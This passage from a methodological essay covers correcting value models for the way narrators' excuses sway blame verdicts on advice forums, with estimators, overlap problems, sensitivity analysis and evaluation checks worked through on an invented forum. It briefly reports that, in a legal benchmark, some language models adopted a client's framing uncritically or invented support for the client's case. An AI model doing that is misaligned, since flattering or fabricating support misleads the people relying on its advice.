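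Σ<sub>i</sub> [T<sub>i</sub>Y<sub>i</sub> / e(c<sub>i</sub>)] / Σ<sub>i</sub> [T<sub>i</sub> / e(c<sub>i</sub>)] − Σ<sub>i</sub> [(1 − T<sub>i</sub>)Y<sub>i</sub> / (1 − e(c<sub>i</sub>))] / Σ<sub>i</sub> [(1 − T<sub>i</sub>) / (1 − e(c<sub>i</sub>))]

Only one in five wrong acts comes with a plain account, so each of those accounts counts five times, to represent itself and four excusing accounts of similar acts. The difference between the weighted blame rates is again −15 points.

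**The doubly robust estimator** starts from outcome regression and corrects it with the weighted prediction errors:

(1/*n*) Σ<sub>i</sub> [μ<sub>1</sub>(c<sub>i</sub>) − μ<sub>0</sub>(c<sub>i</sub>) + T<sub>i</sub>(Y<sub>i</sub> − μ<sub>1</sub>(c<sub>i</sub>)) / e(c<sub>i</sub>) − (1 − T<sub>i</sub>)(Y<sub>i</sub> − μ<sub>0</sub>(c<sub>i</sub>)) / (1 − e(c<sub>i</sub>))]

Suppose the outcome model leaves out conduct and predicts 46.4% blame for every excusing post and 33.3% for every plain one. Outcome regression alone would then give the misleading raw difference of +13 points. The weighted errors average −11.4 points for excusing posts and +16.7 for plain ones. Adding the first average and subtracting the second corrects the estimate to −15 points, apart from rounding (13.0 − 11.4 − 16.7). If the outcome model is right and the propensity scores are wrong, the errors average zero and the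 correction disappears. If both models are wrong, the estimate can be badly off.

Both models use the same record of content, so the doubly robust formula can't correct for a poor record. If *c* contains only the topic of each quarrel, neither model will account for conduct. All three estimators assume that *c* includes everything that affects the verdict and is related to the framing, and that every kind of content appears under both framings. They also assume that an account's verdict doesn't depend on other accounts, and that which readers judge an account is unrelated to how they would judge it. Lin and colleagues note that randomly assigning texts to annotators satisfies the last condition. But forum readers choose what to read from the titles, and a title full of excuses may attract more forgiving readers.

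### When almost everyone makes excuses

Suppose narrators on the invented forum made excuses for 98% of the 500 wrong acts instead of 80%. Ten plain accounts of wrong acts would remain, each with a weight of 50. If their true blame rate is 0.8, the rate observed in ten posts has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10), or about 13 points, compared with 4 points for the original 100 plain accounts. One different verdict would move the estimated blame for plainly told wrong acts by 10 points. The forum's 360 plain posts would give about as much precision as 39 equally weighted ones, by the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*².

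Analysts often cap extreme weights to reduce this noise. In some of their simulations, Neubrander and colleagues reset propensity scores above 0.9 to 0.9 and scores below 0.1 to 0.1. On this forum, the same cap would cut the weight of each of the ten posts from 50 to 10. Wrong acts would then be underrepresented among the plain posts, and inverse-probability weighting would estimate that excuses raise blame by 6 points when they lower it by 15. A doubly robust estimate could correct this error, but its outcome model would have to learn from the same ten posts how readers judge plainly told wrong acts.

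We could also estimate the effect for only some of the posts. Lin and colleagues do this with one of their datasets, averaging over the treated texts because that average requires less overlap. That wouldn't help here, because the 490 excusing accounts of wrong acts would still be compared with only ten plain ones. The average effect for the plain posts is easier to estimate, at about −10 points, but 350 of those 360 posts report acceptable acts, so we learn little from it about wrong ones.

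If there were no plain accounts of wrong acts, outcome regression would still produce an estimate by extrapolating from plain accounts of other conduct, and nothing in the output would indicate this. The analyst should therefore look at the propensity scores even when the chosen estimator doesn't use them.

### Overlap that fails only in the representation

Overlap fails in the example above because narrators almost never describe wrong acts plainly, and no calculation can supply the missing accounts. It can also fail because of how the analyst represents the text. *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) distinguishes the two cases. Even when the same conduct could be framed either way, the estimated propensities will approach 0 or 1 if the representation includes redundant words that reveal the framing. The paper proposes selecting a small subset of the text that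 is enough for adjustment.

Gui and Veitch train a language model to predict each text's outcome under each version of the treatment. They estimate the propensity score from those two predictions alone, then use the predictions and the score in a doubly robust formula. On the invented forum, the predictions would be 60% and 80% for a wrong act and 10% and 20% for an acceptable one. These pairs distinguish wrong acts from acceptable ones without revealing the framing, so the propensity scores return to 0.8 and 0.3.

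The method assumes that the text contains all the confounders and that readers perceive the tone the writer intended. It also depends on the quality of the initial predictions. Gui and Veitch tested it on Amazon music reviews with simulated outcomes, so they knew the true effect. Their 95% confidence intervals were too narrow, containing that effect in 57% to 87% of simulations, depending on the setting. Intervals from the predictions alone contained it in at most 2%.

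The method can also reverse a conclusion. In complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, polite complaints were about 4 points less likely than impolite ones to get a timely response. After adjustment, Gui and Veitch estimated that politeness raised the chance of a timely response by 20 points.

Neubrander and colleagues (2026) argue that such methods can fall into what they call the *confounder trap*, in which a representation rich enough to capture the confounders also captures the treatment. They prove a limit on how much overlap can remain. If the best possible classifier can tell from the representation whether a text is treated with an error rate of 1%, then at most 10% of texts can have propensity scores between 0.1 and 0.9, because the classifier has at least a 10% chance of error on each text in that range.

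To fix this, they hide the words that define the treatment while training the model. They compared this with Gui and Veitch's method on Amazon reviews of health products, again with simulated outcomes. The table gives results for yes-or-no outcomes, with bias in percentage points.

| Method | Texts with propensity scores from 0.1 to 0.9 | Bias, weak confounding | Bias, strong confounding |
|---|---|---|---|
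| Raw comparison | – | 15 | 23 |
| Gui and Veitch, capped scores | 2% | 17 | 19 |
| Masking | 96–98% | 3 | 10 |

The test favors masking because Neubrander and colleagues defined the treatment by lists of positive and negative words and kept only reviews with one kind or the other. Even so, masking left a bias of 10 points when confounding was strong. With numerical outcomes and strong confounding, Gui and Veitch's method had a slightly smaller mean squared error. The comparison is good evidence that treatment words can ruin overlap, but weaker evidence that masking would work for excuses, which no word list defines.

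For quarrels, an event list is a better way to keep framing out of the adjustment. An analyst can check whether it does so by training a classifier to predict the framing from the list alone. On the invented forum, someone who knew only the conduct would guess "excusing" for every wrong act and "plain" for every acceptable one, and would be right 75% of the time. If a classifier reached 99%, the event lists would almost certainly contain traces of tone. On a real forum, nobody knows how accurately conduct alone can predict framing, and high accuracy could also mean that the lists capture finer differences in conduct. Reading the items the classifier relies on most would help distinguish the two explanations.

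Lin and colleagues provide some support for structured records. They compared ways of representing Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs, using a clinical trial as the benchmark. Seven attributes a language model extracted from each post were among the representations least vulnerable to omitted information. One large embedding had much worse overlap than the rest, and compressing it to 200 dimensions helped. But every confidence interval included zero, so the study can't show which representation gives the most accurate estimate.

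Designing the event list on the same posts used to estimate the effect creates a further risk. Egami, Fong and colleagues (2022) warn in *How to make causal inferences using texts* that this can cause overfitting or make the effect impossible to identify, and they recommend splitting the sample. A forum analyst could design the event list on one half of the posts and estimate the effect on the other.

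### Framing measured with error

The formulas treat T<sub>i</sub> as known, but a classifier or a coder has to decide which accounts make excuses. Pryzant and colleagues show how mistakes in those labels change the estimated effect. Let ε<sub>0</sub> be the share of accounts labeled excusing that readers perceive as plain, and ε<sub>1</sub> the share labeled plain that readers perceive as excusing. For accounts with the same content, the estimated effect is the true effect multiplied by 1 − ε<sub>0</sub> − ε<sub>1</sub>. If excuses lower blame for a wrong act by 20 points and both error rates are 10%, the estimated effect is −16 points instead of −20.

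Mistakes of this kind shrink the estimated effect without reversing it, as long as the labels are better than chance and excuses shift blame in the same direction for all content. The second condition is doubtful for advice forums, because self-justification sometimes backfired in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's tests on language models. Suppose excuses lower blame by 20 points for wrong acts but raise it by 10 for acceptable ones, so the average effect is −5. If the two error rates add up to 70% for wrong acts and 10% for acceptable ones, the estimates become −6 and +9, and their average is +1.5.

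Pryzant and colleagues' method, TextCause, first relabels texts that a word list seems to have missed, then adjusts for the rest of the text with a language model. In their simulations it came close to an estimator given the true error rates, although no method did well when the labels were less than 80% accurate. In a deliberately difficult case where the true effect was −15 points, a simpler estimator gave +6, while TextCause gave 0.5, avoiding a large error in the wrong direction but missing the effect almost entirely.

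TextCause did worse in a replication by Maiya (2021). *CausalNLP* used the same simulator and found that TextCause estimated an effect of 10.0 points when the true effect was 15.9. A method based on logistic regression estimated 14.3 and took less than a second to train. Maiya tested only one simulated dataset and suspected that the default settings might explain the poor result. An analyst should still try a simple model first and be suspicious if a more complicated one gives a very different answer.

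### Features that change together

Fong and Grimmer (2023), in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, address a problem that remains even when researchers assign texts to readers at random. Random assignment makes the readers of each text comparable, but the texts may still differ in ways nobody measured. If the versions with excuses are also longer, readers may be responding to the length. Fong and Grimmer call this *aliasing*. To attribute a difference in readers' responses to the excuses, researchers have to assume that the unmeasured features either don't affect readers or are unrelated to the excuses.

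Fong and Grimmer reviewed 51 political science articles that used texts as treatments. Of the 29 survey experiments, 66% were open to aliasing and 97% used only one text per condition. With a single text, even a perfectly controlled change shows only how readers of that text respond. Fong and Grimmer recommend using many texts per condition, which lets researchers measure and adjust for other features afterwards. For an advice forum, this means testing excuses on many quarrels and wording them in several ways.

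They also criticize Pryzant and colleagues for defining the effect in a way that leads to overlap problems. Their own definition averages over the unmeasured features, but it still assumes that each combination of those features occurs both with and without the treatment. A better definition makes the question clearer, but it can't supply plain accounts of conduct that everyone excuses if the data lack them.

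*Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Imai and Nakamura, 2026) proposes generating the texts with a language model, so that the analyst can use the model's internal representation of each text for adjustment. Forum posts already exist, so the model would have to reproduce them. The representations could give the analyst a better description of the wording, but someone would still have to decide which parts of it are moral content.

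### How strong a hidden fact must be

Even a careful event list will miss something. Suppose it doesn't record whether the other party started the quarrel, and readers blame provoked narrators 30 points less. If excusing accounts report provocations more often than plain accounts of the same conduct, the analyst will attribute the effect of the provocations to the excuses. This would explain the whole −15 points only if provocations were 50 percentage points more common in the excusing accounts, for example 70% compared with 20%. If that seems implausible, excuses probably have some effect of their own.

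This calculation is a simple *sensitivity analysis*. Lin and colleagues use a more general version that doesn't require the analyst to name the missing fact:

|bias| ≤ σ × ν × C<sub>Y</sub> × C<sub>D</sub>

Here σ² is the average squared error of the outcome model, and ν² is the average squared weight, which grows as overlap gets worse. The analyst chooses C<sub>Y</sub>² and C<sub>D</sub>². C<sub>Y</sub>² is the share of the remaining variation in verdicts that the missing facts would explain, and C<sub>D</sub>² is the proportional increase in the average squared weight that including those facts would cause.

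Dividing the size of the estimate by σν gives the *robustness value*, the smallest product of C<sub>Y</sub> and C<sub>D</sub> at which the bound allows a true effect of zero.

| Wrong acts told with excuses | σ | ν | σν | Robustness value of a −15-point estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.43 | 2.35 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| 98% | 0.43 | 5.28 | 2.29 | 0.065 |

On the original forum, missing facts could overturn the result if they explained 15% of the remaining variation in verdicts and raised the average squared weight by 15%. With poor overlap, 6.5% for each would be enough. So when plain accounts are scarce, an estimate is easier to overturn as well as noisier.

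To judge whether 15% is a lot, the analyst can leave out something known to matter and see how much explanatory power is lost. Lin and colleagues did this with the weight-loss posts by dropping categories such as exercise and, in a harsher test, masking the drug names and body weights. The lower bound on their estimate stayed above zero in each case. However, this bound leaves out sampling error, and the ordinary confidence interval included zero, so the result may be too noisy to trust even if it withstands plausible omissions. A forum analyst could drop the field for broken promises in the same way, though the comparison helps only if the unknown facts are no more important than promises.

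All of this concerns facts that readers could see but the analyst failed to record. A fact that the narrator omitted needs a different calculation, because readers who never learn it can't respond to it. Suppose 10% of the narrators whose conduct looks acceptable left out something that would have raised blame from 20% to 80%. The average blame for what really happened would be 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 26%. It would reach 50% only if half the narrators had left out such a fact. The builder can't learn the true share from the forum, but can report how large it would have to be to change a conclusion.

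### Penalties for sensitivity to framing

A builder can also try to train the value model itself to disregard framing. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, formalize that aim. If X(*z*) is the text a narrator would have written with framing *z*, a model *m* is *counterfactually invariant* to framing when

*m*(X(*z*)) = *m*(X(*z*′))

for every pair of framings *z* and *z*′. A forum corpus contains only one version of each account, so nobody can check this condition on it directly. Veitch and colleagues instead derive patterns that an invariant model's predictions should show in ordinary data, and add a penalty during training when the predictions depart from them.

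The right pattern depends on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text. When people vote on whether a product review is helpful, the text comes first. If something else, such as the type of product, makes positive reviews get more votes, an invariant model's predictions should have the same distribution for positive and negative reviews. When a reviewer gives a film a star rating and then explains it, the rating comes first. Fans of romantic comedies may give higher ratings, so an invariant model can predict higher ratings for that genre overall. Its predictions should have the same distribution across genres only among films with the same rating. How the data were selected can also make this within-label comparison necessary, even if the text comes first. Veitch and colleagues warn that the wrong penalty may fail to produce invariance or discard useful information.

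The helpful-votes case resembles an advice forum in that readers judge after reading, but in the causal graph that Veitch and colleagues use, nothing influences both the feature to ignore and the rest of the text. On an advice forum, the events influence both how narrators frame the story, which is the feature to ignore, and what they report. Veitch and colleagues note that omitting a common cause like this can break the connection between their penalties and invariance.

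The table shows the consequences for two of the models from the invented forum. Each figure is the average predicted blame for excusing posts minus the average for plain posts, in percentage points. A penalty on average predictions would push that difference toward zero.

| Posts compared | Model that uses the whole text | Model that judges every act as if told plainly |
|---|---|---|
| All posts | 13 | 30 |
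| Posts with blaming verdicts | 5 | 24 |
| Posts with clearing verdicts | 13 | 29 |
| Wrong acts only | −20 | 0 |
| Acceptable acts only | −10 | 0 |

The model in the last column ignores framing, yet both standard comparisons penalize it more than they penalize the model that rewards excuses. Excusing posts report more wrong acts, so a fair model should assign their narrators more blame on average. A model that used only conduct could equalize its average predictions between framings across all posts only by giving wrong and acceptable acts the same score. Veitch and colleagues propose penalties that compare whole distributions instead of averages, but a fair model's distributions would also differ here.

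Comparing posts with the same conduct gives the right answer, as the last two rows show. The comparison requires conduct labels or event lists, at least for the training posts. A builder who has faithful rewrites can instead penalize any difference between a model's predictions for the excusing and plain versions of the same account.

An invariant model trained on the original verdicts will still be too lenient, like the framing-blind model described earlier. To get the plain-account verdicts, the builder can give the model the event list and a separate framing label during training, then set the label to "plain" for every prediction. The builder can also train on the plain accounts alone, weighting each by 1 / (1 − e(*c*)) to restore the forum's mix of conduct. Both methods need enough plain accounts of each kind of conduct. With ten plain accounts of wrong acts, each would get a weight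 of 50, as in the estimate, and the training data would be just as noisy.

The reward-model experiments described earlier suggest caution about any such training. Training on rewritten examples brought Bharadwaj and colleagues' models only modestly closer to human judges, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's models lost the most accuracy on cases that reversed a correlation from training. A builder should therefore test a value model on unusual combinations of framing and conduct, such as wrong acts described plainly.

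### What removal takes with it

A critic can object that all these methods risk removing moral content. If people who act wrongly make more excuses, information about their conduct also predicts excuses, so deleting everything that predicts excuses will delete that information too.

Neubrander and colleagues showed in simulations that good overlap alone doesn't prove an adjustment worked. They applied LEACE, which removes all linear information about a chosen feature from a representation. Overlap then looked almost perfect, with practically no propensity scores close to 0 or 1. But estimates of the true effect, which was 0.5, were off by 0.11 on average, exactly as much as the raw comparison, because LEACE had also removed the information needed for adjustment. Masking the treatment words reduced the bias to about 0.01.

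This objection to blanket removal is convincing, but it is weaker against methods that hold recorded content fixed, because they allow conduct to predict framing and remove only differences between accounts of the same conduct. Their weakness is that the record may leave out something that matters. If an event list has no field for motives, a model trained to ignore everything outside the list will treat a householder who wanted to save a salesman's time the same as one who wanted to humiliate him.

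Veitch and colleagues leave the analyst to decide which associations are spurious for a given use, since a penalty cannot determine this. A reasonable compromise for motives is to record the claimed motive without the narrator's wording, as in "The narrator says he closed the door quickly to save the salesman's time." The model can then give the claim whatever weight readers give it in a plain account. A narrator can still invent a considerate motive, but phrasing it well no longer gives it extra weight.

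## Checking that a correction worked

A successful correction can lower a value model's accuracy on the obvious test, predicting forum verdicts that weren't in its training data, because framing also swayed the readers who gave those verdicts.

Suppose excuses on the forum of a thousand invented posts cut blame for wrong acts from 80% to 30%, instead of to 60%. A model that followed the forum would clear the 400 narrators who made excuses for wrong acts and match 77.5% of all the verdicts. A model that judged every act as if it were told plainly would blame those narrators and match only 61.5%.

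Researchers who study unfair treatment of groups face the same problem. *ABCFair* (2024), a comparison of methods for making classifiers fairer, used a school-performance dataset with both biased and unbiased labels. Classifiers lost accuracy on the biased labels as they became fairer but gained accuracy on the unbiased ones, where the methods that had looked better on the biased labels did worse. *How to be fair?* (2024) calls the trade-off between fairness and accuracy false for this reason. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) finds in a theoretical model that a fairness rule can improve true accuracy, but that biased data can stop the rule from working. A lower forum score is not evidence of success either, since a correction that ruined the model would also lower it.

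Four other checks are more informative:

| Check | Data needed | Result to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Random framings | a few hundred accounts in two framings, with new human verdicts | the model gives both versions the blame that readers give the plain one |
| Paired accounts | accounts of each conflict from both sides | the model blames the same person equally, whoever narrates |
| Known effects | texts with outcomes set by a formula, or a randomized experiment | the adjustment method recovers the true effect |
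| Changed facts | accounts with one relevant fact altered, with human verdicts on both versions | the model's verdict changes about as much as readers' verdicts do |

### Random framings

To check the correction, the builder sets aside some accounts before training, produces an excusing and a plain version of each, and randomly assigns new readers to the versions. If plain framing is the chosen standard, the readers' verdicts on the plain version are the right answers for both versions.

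Comparing the model's predictions for the two versions isn't enough, because the framing-blind model described earlier would treat them identically and still be too lenient on wrong acts. Testing with a different rewriter from the one used in training also helps, since the model may have learned to ignore only the first rewriter's habits.

The number of verdicts needed for each version is roughly

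*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two blame rates, 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. To detect a 5-point drop from 50% to 45%, the builder needs about 1,560 verdicts per version, or 3,120 in all. That is about four times as many as for a 10-point drop.

The formula treats the verdicts as independent and ignores differences between accounts. If the effect of framing has a standard deviation of 10 points across accounts, and eight readers judge each version, the builder needs about 227 accounts and 3,600 verdicts. At the pay assumed earlier, that costs about $1,450. With 50 readers per version, 63 accounts would be enough but would require 6,300 verdicts, so adding accounts is cheaper than adding readers. A builder who wants separate estimates for wrong and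 acceptable acts needs the full number of accounts for each.

These figures are for measuring how framing affects people. A model's predictions contain no sampling noise from readers, so if the gap between its predictions for the two versions also varies by 10 points across accounts, 32 accounts are enough to detect an average gap of 5 points. Failing to detect a gap doesn't prove it is zero, so the builder should report the confidence interval, which for the human experiment above would be about 3.5 points either side of the estimate.

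### Where to find paired accounts

Both parties to a quarrel occasionally post about it. Reagle describes a woman whose husband recognized her story when a YouTuber read it aloud. He found unkind comments about himself and asked to post his side from her account. The same woman later wrote about being sent home with the wrong baby, so both accounts may be fiction. Even when both accounts are genuine, the second narrator may have read the comments on the first post and can answer them.

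Formal disputes are easier to collect. *DRAssist* (2025) uses 104 car-insurance disputes from an Indian consumer commission and 351 domain-name disputes in which the respondent submitted arguments. A tester must remove the analysis from the case documents because it could reveal the result. A bigger limitation is that the party with the better legal case may still have behaved badly.

Records from outside the two accounts can show what a party left out. *DLawBench* (2026) compares a client's story with the court record to test language models acting as lawyers. Some models adopted the client's framing without checking it or invented support for the client's case. Someone who had only the client's story could have mistaken their responses for good advice.

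Researchers can also assign people roles in an invented dispute. *KODIS* (Hale, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025) collected thousands of dialogues in which participants from over 75 countries played a buyer and a seller. According to *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution* (2025), the buyer read that they had ordered a Kobe Bryant basketball jersey for a sick nephew and received the wrong item, while the seller read that the buyer had bought a generic jersey. Asking both participants to describe the dispute in writing afterwards would produce realistic pairs of accounts. But the participants received different facts, so a fair judge could give the two accounts different verdicts.

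*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids that problem by using 60 disputes, each with one set of facts and a paragraph from each party's point of view. In the paper's test, a model is given both paragraphs, and which party is the user varies. A tester can instead supply the paragraphs separately to a value model that judges one account at a time. Sixty disputes may be too few, though. If the change in blame varies by 20 points between disputes, a test of this size can reliably detect an average change of about 7 points, but not 5.

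The comparison has to track the blame assigned to one person across both accounts. When that person narrates, their blame is the model's probability of YTA plus ESH. When the other party narrates, it is the probability of NTA plus ESH. A model that ignored the text and always predicted the label shares in Scruples would assign the same person 35% blame in their own account and 59% in the other party's. This gap comes from the forum's tendency to clear narrators rather than from the wording, so comparing paired accounts measures that tendency along with any effect of framing.

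Comparing verdicts from models that answer in prose requires a rule for what counts as a different verdict. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* compares answers to first- and third-person versions of a post by asking whether they assign fault for the same act in the same way. Opening with sympathy doesn't count as a difference. This rule is sensible, but the instructions also tell the comparing model to prefer "same" when unsure, which could hide small changes in the verdict.

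### Methods tested against known effects

A builder who relies on statistical adjustment should also test the method itself. Nobody knows the true effect of framing on a real forum, so researchers build *semi-synthetic* datasets, which combine real text with outcomes they generate by formula.

*Adjusting for Confounders with Text* (Weld, West and colleagues, 2020) reports 648 experiments testing nine methods of using text to identify comparable users. The researchers randomly divided Reddit and Twitter users into two groups, then distinguished the groups by adding invented posts about events such as illness to the users' posting histories. They then assigned treatments and outcomes with known probabilities.

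In the placebo test, the true average effect was zero, but eight of the nine methods found a statistically significant effect. The test was severe because the treatment raised the chance of the outcome by 90 percentage points in one group and lowered it by 90 in the other. Excuses are unlikely to have such large opposite effects, so the failure rate may be lower on a forum. A builder still has good reason to run a placebo test before believing a small effect.

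Weld and colleagues also found that estimates could get worse even as classifiers became more accurate. When they made treatment depend more strongly on the group, their classifiers got better at predicting who was treated, but the bias grew because fewer users were comparable. A neural method did well with 3,200 training users but did worse than simple word counts with fewer.

In *Generating Synthetic Text Data to Evaluate Causal Inference Methods*, Wood-Doughty, Shpitser and Dredze (2021) generated the text as well. They set the true effect at +10 points and arranged the confounding so that a raw comparison would show −10. The confounder was hidden, but it influenced the text. The table shows the range of average errors, in percentage points, across different strengths of that influence. Ignoring the text gives an error of 20.

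| Method | Texts from a 16-word vocabulary | Sentences from GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching on topics | 1–19 | 16–20 |
| Matching on propensity scores | 5–17 | 10–17 |
| Inverse-probability weighting | 1–19 | 9–20 |
| Predicting the confounder and correcting for errors | 0–11 | 1–10 |

On the more realistic sentences, matching and weighting removed only about half the bias at best. The last method did much better, but it needs examples labeled with the confounder to train a classifier and measure its error rates. Whenever that classifier was more than 80% accurate, the estimated effect was within 5 points of the truth. For the other methods, the accuracy of the classifier that predicted treatment was little help in predicting the error on GPT-2 sentences.

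This is a good reason to pay people to label the conduct in a sample of forum posts. But Wood-Doughty and colleagues studied an easier problem, because their texts reflected only the confounder, while forum accounts also contain the framing.

Semi-synthetic tests depend on the formula that generates the outcomes. Keith, Feldman and colleagues (2023), in *RCT Rejection Sampling for Causal Estimation Evaluation*, start from a real randomized experiment instead and discard some cases to create confounding. They keep a case that has treatment *t* and confounder *c* with probability

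P\*(*t* | *c*) / (M × P(*t*))

P(*t*) is the treatment's share in the experiment, P\* is the share the tester wants for each value of the confounder, and M is a constant that keeps every probability at or below 1.

A builder could do this with, say, 1,600 verdicts from the random-framings check, 400 for each combination of conduct and framing. If excuses are to accompany 80% of wrong acts and 30% of acceptable ones, M is 1.6. For wrong acts, the builder keeps all 400 verdicts on excusing accounts and about 100 of the 400 on plain ones. For acceptable acts, the builder keeps about 150 on excusing accounts and 350 on plain ones. This recreates the thousand invented posts, where the raw comparison gives +13 points. The full experiment gives −15, so a good adjustment method should get close to −15 from the thousand kept verdicts.

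Keith and colleagues tested corrections for confounding using an experiment on an academic search engine, with the titles and abstracts of papers as the text. With no adjustment, the average error was 21% of the true effect. Outcome regression with linear models raised it to 146%, while a doubly robust estimator using decision trees did about as well as adjusting for the confounder directly. The linear models and the decision trees predicted almost equally well on new data, so an analyst who checked only predictive accuracy would not have noticed the problem.

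The test closest to forum framing is in *Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs*, the study described earlier in which Claude judged angrier versions of forum posts. The paper's own method, which trains a model to predict outcomes for both original and altered posts, had an average error of 5 points, and the doubly robust estimator had an error of 10 points. Inverse-probability weighting had an error of 155 on a scale where no real effect can exceed 1, because some propensity scores were almost 0 or 1. Even the best of these methods is too imprecise to measure a 5-point effect.

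*End-To-End Causal Effect Estimation from Unstructured Natural Language Data* (Dhawan, 2024) reports better results. Language models extracted the relevant variables from text, and the resulting estimates fell within 3 percentage points of those from randomized trials on six datasets, two of them synthetic. This supports using structured records such as event lists. It is weaker evidence about framing, since a clinical trial tests a treatment patients receive, not the wording of their posts.

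### Changing a fact that matters

A model can stop responding to framing because it has stopped responding to anything in the story, including what was done. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) tested whether language models still identify the same moral considerations when a prompt contains emotional distractions or irrelevant details. They mostly did, but the paper warns that a model giving generic answers would score as perfectly consistent.

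To check that the corrected model still responds to facts, the builder changes one relevant fact and leaves the framing alone. In an account of not helping a friend move, the builder could add "I had promised twice that I would help", which should raise blame. Another version could say that the friend had already found enough helpers, which should lower it. A third could add an irrelevant sentence of similar length, such as one about the color of the van, which should leave blame unchanged. A model that assigns more blame whenever an account gets longer would respond correctly to the promise but fail on the other two.

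Readers should judge these versions too, because a model's judgments can shift in the right direction but by far too little. However, people's judgments can also change for morally irrelevant reasons. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) lists features known to affect moral judgment, including how close the people are to each other and how emotionally striking the case is. Closeness can create real obligations, but emotional impact is partly what the builder is trying to remove. So the builder should choose which facts to change before collecting verdicts, using the same division between moral content and framing as in training.

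### Reading the results together

The table below uses invented numbers for three models. The topic-only model receives only the kind of quarrel and which person to judge, such as "the one who canceled". The paired accounts report the same facts. Adding a broken promise raises readers' blame by 30 points.

| Measure (invented numbers) | Ideal | Uncorrected | Corrected | Topic only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
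| Change in a person's blame when the other party narrates (points) | 0 | 22 | 6 | 0 |
| Rise in blame after adding a broken promise (points) | 30 | 28 | 25 | 0 |
| Average error against readers' verdicts on plain accounts (points) | 0 | 15 | 7 | 24 |
| Accuracy on held-out forum verdicts | – | 76% | 72% | 65% |

The topic-only model passes the narrator-swap test perfectly because it gives everyone who cancels on a friend the same blame, whoever tells the story. But it fails the changed-facts test completely, since someone who broke two promises gets the same blame as someone who made none. The uncorrected model would score best on forum accuracy, even though its verdicts depend heavily on who is narrating.

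The corrected model is the best choice of the three, although it responds slightly less to the broken promise than the uncorrected model does. The builder should find out whether this loss is spread evenly across kinds of conduct or comes from a few. The builder should also report the average size of the changes, ignoring direction, alongside the noise floor, because opposite changes can cancel out in the 6-point average.

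### What to disclose

A report of the results should state which framing the builder chose as the standard, what counted as moral content, and how many accounts and verdicts were used. It should also say who the new readers were and how the builder found or wrote the paired accounts. For rewritten accounts, it should name the model, give its instructions, and state how many rewrites failed a check of the facts. It should give confidence intervals with the results for each kind of conduct.

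If the builder tried ten corrections and published the one that scored best, that score will probably overstate how well it works. The report should list all ten and give the chosen model's results on accounts that weren't used to choose it. It should also include forum accuracy, labeled as agreement with the forum. Any adjusted estimate should come with the range of the propensity scores and a sensitivity analysis.

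The report should also say whether any test used information from outside the narrator's account. Without such a test, a model could pass every check and still clear a narrator who left out the worst thing they did.
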